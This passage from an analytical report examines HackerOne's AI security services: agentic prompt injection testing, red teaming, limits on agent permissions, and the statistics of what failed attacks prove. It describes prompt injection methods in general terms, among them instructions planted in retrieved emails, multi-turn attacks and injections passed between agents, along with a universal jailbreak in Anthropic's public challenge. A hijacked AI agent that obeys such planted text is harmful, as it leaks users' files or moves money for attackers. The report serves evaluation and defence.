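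She replies that people understand how a business works. She gave Zorz the examples of a refund process that someone can abuse and several harmless-looking behaviours that together let an attacker take over an account. This is plausible, but she has become less confident about how long people will keep this advantage. In 2025 she told CRN that she did not expect the central role of ethical hackers to change even over ten years. In November 2026 she declined to say how long people would remain better at judging what a flaw means.

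Sprague's argument implies that vendors whose AI both writes and reviews code should never let the same model do both unchecked. A vendor could let customers send reviews to a rival's model or to a fuzzer, a conventional tool that feeds a program malformed inputs to find failures. It could also record which model wrote each change and which one approved it. Sprague adds that AI can draft a patch but not certify it, so someone or something else would have to approve it. These measures would slow vendors down, and speed is much of what they sell. Customers wouldn't have to buy a bug bounty, because a different model or a fuzzer would also satisfy her conclusion.

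### Return on Mitigation

In CPO Magazine, Sprague also advised security chiefs seeking money to show boards a measure called Return on Mitigation, which compares the losses a company has supposedly avoided with what it spent. She argued that ordinary return on investment overlooks the breaches that security prevents. She wrote that in 2025 HackerOne's customers had saved $3 billion in "mitigated loss", or 15 times their spending.

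The logic is sound, since a prevented breach is worth something, but nobody can observe a loss that did not happen. Sprague's figures imply spending of about $200 million, and if the savings came from the roughly 85,000 valid reports in HackerOne's 2025 data, each report saved about $35,000. That would be right if, say, each flaw had a 1% chance of causing a $3.5 million breach. If the chance were 0.1%, the return would fall from 15 times the spending to 1.5 times. The estimate must also assume that the customer would not have found the flaw more cheaply some other way, and it should exclude flaws still in the backlog. A board could reasonably ask to see the probabilities before accepting the multiple, particularly because the company that supplies it also sells the service.

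### Limiting what an agent can do

The Frontier Model Forum's list of controls for companies that deploy agents begins with sandboxing (running the agent in a closed environment) and least privilege (giving it only the access its task requires). The Forum also wants these limits enforced outside the model's reasoning, like the mail server's rule on recipients in the email example.

Sprague has said little about how to manage agents' permissions and identities. She named excessive agency as a threat in November 2025, but none of her three imperatives is to reduce an agent's permissions. She told CRN that agent identity was a challenge but didn't propose a solution, and the investments she described to McKinsey were in testing, validation and repair. Others are more specific. The leaders IANS covered want each agent to have its own identity, permissions specific to its task, and an audit trail.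 In SC Media, Ben Hanson of the vendor Zenity favours "least agency", which would limit an agent's freedom to act as well as its access. Forrester's *Chasing AI Won't Save You From Ignoring Endpoint Security* recommends least privilege, separated networks and limits on what software can run, all of which security teams have advocated for decades.

Elastic's triage system is a good example of isolation, because it reads text from strangers and any report could contain a prompt injection. The agent that analyses a report cannot post anything. It saves its verdict to a file, and a separate program, which holds the HackerOne credentials, copies the verdict into an internal comment. Any live test runs on a different machine, inside a container with no internet access by default, and the machine deletes itself within 30 minutes. An attacker might still trick the agent into a wrong verdict, but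 the agent has no direct way to publish it or approve a payment.

A newer design called CaMeL applies limits to the data. It turns the user's request into a small program, and the software running that program tracks where each piece of data came from and enforces rules on its use. In the email example, it could trace the outside address to a stranger's message and refuse to send files there. The Frontier Model Forum discusses another limit, granting permissions for one task and revoking them afterwards, but notes that this is awkward for recurring jobs such as updating a calendar every day.

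Sprague could fairly answer that testing exposes excessive permissions. A researcher who attacked the email assistant would soon discover how much its search account could access. But the company could have learned this by checking the account's permissions before deploying the agent, without paying anyone to attack it.

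## How does HackerOne test AI agents, and what can a test prove?

HackerOne (2026) launched Agentic Prompt Injection Testing on 18 March 2026. The service uses an AI agent to attack a customer's AI system and find out whether prompt injection can do real harm there. Customers buy it as part of either AI red teaming or a penetration test of an application built on a language model.

### How the test works

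Singh and Bozdemir describe the stages in their launch post. Applied to the email assistant, they would go roughly like this:

1. The customer and HackerOne agree the scope, say the inbox, the search tool and the mail tool. The testing agent surveys the system and writes a plan of what it will try and why.
2. The agent attacks over several turns. If the assistant ignores one attempt, the agent can use the response to choose the next.
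3. It plants instructions in material that the assistant retrieves, such as supplier emails or stored contracts.
4. It checks what the tools will do for a hijacked assistant. Where several agents work together, it also checks whether one passes the attacker's instructions to another.
5. It confirms the effect. An assistant that replies "sending the files now" may have sent nothing.
6. It records the whole exchange, so that the customer's engineers can repeat the attack, and adds a severity rating.

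Human researchers then confirm the results, according to HackerOne's *H1 AI Red Teaming*. They also look for attacks the agent would miss. A person might notice, for example, that the accounts team pays any invoice the manager forwards, so a thief could gain more from a false summary than from the files.

Some independent evidence supports using both agents and people. *Stanford's Test Proves the Point* (Aggarwal and Singh) describes a study by Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and the company Gray Swan AI, in which ten professional testers and six AI systems attacked a university network of about 8,000 machines. The best AI system came second overall. But it had a false-positive rate of 18%, and all six AI systems missed a critical flaw in a web interface that nearly 80% of the people found. The study tested an ordinary network rather than an AI agent. It also used models of the GPT-5 generation,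 so the gap between AI systems and people may well be smaller now.

HackerOne sells several services with similar names:

| Service | Who attacks | What they attack |
|---|---|---|
| Agentic Prompt Injection Testing | An AI agent, with people confirming results | AI applications and agents |
| AI red teaming | Human researchers, now always with that agent | AI models, applications and agents |
| H1 Agentic Pentest | AI agents and human testers | Mostly ordinary web applications |
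| Continuous Testing | AI agents alone | Mostly ordinary web applications |

HackerOne's AI red teaming lasts 15 or 30 days, according to its *H1 AI Red Teaming (AIRT)*. It begins with a workshop on what the customer most wants to prevent. HackerOne then picks suitable testers from over a thousand researchers who specialise in AI, and they look for toxic or biased output as well as ways to break in.

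The agent-run penetration test differs in that the agents are the attackers and the target is usually ordinary software. When HackerOne (2026) launched it on 26 January, the company warned that fully autonomous testing "often delivers shallow, unverified results". HackerOne now sells Continuous Testing, which its *H1 Continuous Testing & Agentic Pentest* describes as fully agentic. Perhaps its agents have improved enough to justify the change.

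The rewards for red teaming affect what people look for. In an example price list, HackerOne suggests $7,000 for a high-impact prompt injection and $1,500 for excessive agency. A researcher who notices that the assistant's search account can open 49,980 unnecessary files has a good reason to keep working until an injection exploits that access. This produces more convincing reports, but some excessive permissions may go unreported when no injection succeeds.

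### The argument about guardrails

Three of Sprague's colleagues make the case for the prompt injection test. Sandeep Singh, who leads product strategy, and Naz Bozdemir, the lead product researcher, argue that guardrails judge only whether a single request or response looks risky. Guardrails don't show what happens when an attacker spreads an attack over several messages, plants text in a retrieved document, or exploits the trust between agents. Singh and Bozdemir say that finding out requires attacking the whole system. Nidhi Aggarwal, the chief product officer, says in the launch release that security teams can't rely on "static controls or runtime filters alone".

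This is right about damage. The same hidden passage is fairly harmless in an assistant that can write only to the manager but serious in one that can write to anyone, and a filter that scans the passage has no information about which assistant it is protecting. But a guardrail works on every message, and a good one can block many attacks, whereas a test blocks none. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a paper from the AI developer Anthropic, reports that 86% of 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts succeeded against the company's Claude model without guardrails, and 4.4% succeeded with them. About 440 prompts still succeeded, so testers would have plenty to find at a company with a filter this good.

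Singh and Bozdemir also cite the 540% rise in prompt injection reports and the survey figure of 40% for prompt injection, jailbreaks and guardrail bypasses combined. The 40% probably comes from HackerOne's January and February 2026 survey of 303 security leaders at organisations with revenue of at least $250 million, in which case about 121 people reported at least one of the three problems. But Singh and Bozdemir's post also describes a survey of 99 customer representatives, and doesn't make clear which survey produced the figure.

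The survey also contains some evidence on whether testing works. HackerOne reported that 84% of all respondents had an AI-related attack or vulnerability in the past year. The figure was 89% among those in its "gap", which HackerOne's *The Expanding AI Attack Surface* defines as testing 60% or less of their AI systems. That group made up 34% of the sample, so the rate among everyone else must have been about 81% ((84 − 0.34 × 89) / 0.66). With roughly 100 people in one group and 200 in the other, chance could almost explain the eight-point difference.

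Organisations that test at least 91% of their systems were 16% less likely to report an incident. HackerOne says this demonstrates that "coverage reduces likelihood", but it doesn't, because the security teams at these organisations are probably better in other ways too. However, the survey's incidents include vulnerabilities as well as attacks, and organisations that test more will discover more of their vulnerabilities. Testing could therefore help more than these figures suggest.

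### What failed attacks show

A single successful attack proves a flaw, such as when the assistant sends a confidential file to the tester. Failed attacks are much weaker evidence that the guardrails work, although Singh and Prins (2026) write in *Responsible AI at HackerOne* that the company's test can "prove your guardrails hold under real-world pressure".

If a tester makes 300 independent attempts, each with the same chance of success, *p*, the probability that all of them fail is (1 − *p*)^300. If *p* is 1%, this is 0.99^300, or about 0.05. So a system against which 1% of attempts succeed would still pass the test about one time in 20.

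This is an instance of the rule of three, which puts the 95% upper bound on the success rate at about 3/*n* after *n* attempts with no successes. For 300 attempts, the bound is 1%. The true rate could be far lower, even zero, but the test can't rule out 1%. At that rate, an attacker who made 10,000 attempts would succeed about 100 times, and one who sent 100 emails would have a 63% chance of at least one success. Lowering the bound to one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 attempts without a success.

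Even the 1% bound is too low if the attempts resemble one another. Three hundred rewordings of ten basic ideas may give little more information than ten attempts, and the upper bound after ten failed attempts is about 26%.

Attackers also don't choose their attempts at random. Suppose one phrasing in 1,000 works every time. A tester who tries 300 phrasings at random will miss all the working ones about 74% of the time. An attacker who finds one can reuse it, so their success rate will be close to 100% until someone fixes the flaw.

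Anthropic and HackerOne saw something like this in February 2025, when they invited the public to get past the filters on Claude. The 339 participants had to extract answers to eight forbidden questions about chemical weapons. Nobody got all eight answers in the first five days. Four participants did in the next two, one of them with a universal jailbreak, a single technique that worked on every question. Participants held more than 300,000 chats in total. If they spread them evenly over the week, about 214,000 had failed by the end of the fifth day, and the rule of three would have put the expected number of successes in the remaining chats at 1.2 at most. This comparison is rough, since one chat was not a full attempt at all eight questions. Anthropic also announced prize money on the third day, which probably brought more serious effort.

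The quotation about this challenge on HackerOne's red teaming page is wrong. In it, Anthropic's research team reports 300,000 interactions, 3,700 hours of work and "zero universal jailbreaks". The first two figures match the public challenge, but participants in that challenge did find a universal jailbreak, as HackerOne reported in *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. The zero matches an earlier prototype test, in which 183 people spent over 3,000 hours without finding one. The mistake is probably accidental, since it denies HackerOne's own researchers credit for their success, but a buyer who relied on it would think the filters had withstood the public challenge.

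AI systems also keep changing after they are tested. Sprague said in the March survey release that they evolve "with every model update, integration, and data connection". If the manager's company gives the email assistant a new tool or switches it to a new model, the 300 failures came from a system that no longer exists. Engineers can easily check whether a known flaw has returned by replaying the old attacks after each change, but this won't reveal a flaw that the new tool created.

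HackerOne's own advice also limits what a test can prove. The launch release describes attacks on live applications, but the company's red teaming guidance recommends using a separate test environment where possible and changing the model little during testing. This protects real data and makes results repeatable. However, if the test copy of the email assistant uses a mail server that blocks all outside addresses, an attack could fail there and succeed in the real system.

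Sprague concludes from this change that testing must be continuous. The conclusion follows, though it also means buying more testing. A limit on permissions, such as the mail server's rule on recipients, has the advantage of still working when the model changes.

### How good is the test?

A buyer would want to know what share of real flaws the test finds, but HackerOne doesn't give that figure in its launch release, launch post or product page. There also seems to be no public, independent comparison with a rival's test.

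The nearest published figure is for the agent-run penetration test. Agarwal, in *The Agents Behind Hackerone Agentic PTaaS*, reports "approximately 88% accurate, fix-verified findings" on HackerOne's own benchmark suite, which includes deliberately vulnerable applications. He doesn't explain what the 88% measures. If it is the share of reported flaws that were real, then 12% were false alarms, yet he also writes that the agent "reduced noise to zero" compared with a Claude Sonnet 4.5 approach. If it is the share of known flaws that the agent found, it missed 12%. Either way, the figure is for ordinary software, and a buyer can learn almost nothing from it about prompt injection.

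High benchmark scores may not mean much. Cobalt, a rival testing company, apparently reshaped its agents to reach the score in *We Scored 99% on AI Pentesting Benchmarks*, and says it prefers to ask whether it would trust the resulting report. HackerOne's Willis similarly writes in *Why Real-World Testing Makes Agentic Pentesting Smarter Over Time* that static test data "ages quickly". Aggarwal and Singh have called for more independent studies of AI testers. A useful study of this product would plant known prompt injection flaws in several agents and count how many each vendor found, along with its false alarms.

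### HackerOne's own agents and suppliers

HackerOne runs its own AI agents under the name Hai. Hai began as an assistant in February 2024 and became a team of four agents in October 2025, according to SiliconANGLE's *HackerOne advances offensive security with agentic AI system* (2025). It faces much the same danger as the email assistant, because it reads reports written by strangers and can look up confidential details of customers' security flaws. *Discovering an Invisible Prompt Injection in HackerOne's GenAI* (Matthews, 2024) describes a prompt injection flaw that two outside researchers found in Hai.

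Singh and Prins say HackerOne uses AI red teaming and Agentic Prompt Injection Testing on new Hai features, though they give no results. Researchers can also attack Hai at any time through the company's bug bounty. The bounty matters because HackerOne's *Hai Security & Trust* promises only "at least annual" AI red teaming and penetration testing, and a yearly test would miss most of the changes Sprague warns about. HackerOne also restricts what a hijacked Hai could do. Hai can open only what its current user can open, and by default it can't send messages or change data without approval.

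Anthropic is both a customer and a supplier of HackerOne. HackerOne tests Anthropic's systems, and Claude powers Hai, as Anthropic's *HackerOne’s Hai accelerates vulnerability validation by 75% with Claude* describes. Each company quotes the other's executives in its marketing. HackerOne therefore has a commercial reason to avoid embarrassing Anthropic, but there is no sign that it has withheld anything, and its 2025 account of the challenge reported the universal jailbreak.

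The more practical concern is shared blind spots. Singh and Prins name only Amazon Web Services and Anthropic as outside companies that process data for HackerOne's AI, so the prompt injection test may well run on Claude. If a customer's agent also runs on Claude, the test could miss weaknesses they share, which is the problem Sprague raised about models reviewing their own code. In September HackerOne (2026) made OpenAI's models an option in three products for checking and repairing code, which did not include Agentic Prompt Injection Testing.

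HackerOne's relationship with its researchers is also under some strain. After the January launch, some feared that the company was using their reports to train agents that would replace them. Sprague denied that it trains generative AI on researchers' submissions, according to SC Media's *HackerOne clarifies AI training stance amid researcher concerns*. The security newsletter tl;dr sec summarises a later complaint by the researcher Joel Margolis that HackerOne advertised Continuous Testing as trained on customers' "prior H1 Bounty findings" and withdrew the claim only after researchers objected. If skilled researchers leave over this, HackerOne's human testing will get worse.

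That human half is also the basis of HackerOne's claim to be the "only platform" that combines agentic exploit testing with expert-led testing "from its global community of security researchers". Read literally, this is almost true by definition, since no rival has HackerOne's community. The separate parts are easier to find elsewhere. Palo Alto Networks' *How AI Red Teaming Evolves with the Agentic Attack Surface* describes a test in which one prompt made a financial assistant carry out a $900 transaction. Cobalt sells both agent-run and human-led penetration tests. Microsoft offers a free tool, PyRIT, and Cloud Security Alliance's *Evaluating PyRIT for Agentic AI Red Teaming* is about how useful it is for attacking agents. HackerOne may still have the most human testers to combine with such a tool, but without detection rates a buyer can't tell how much they improve the test.
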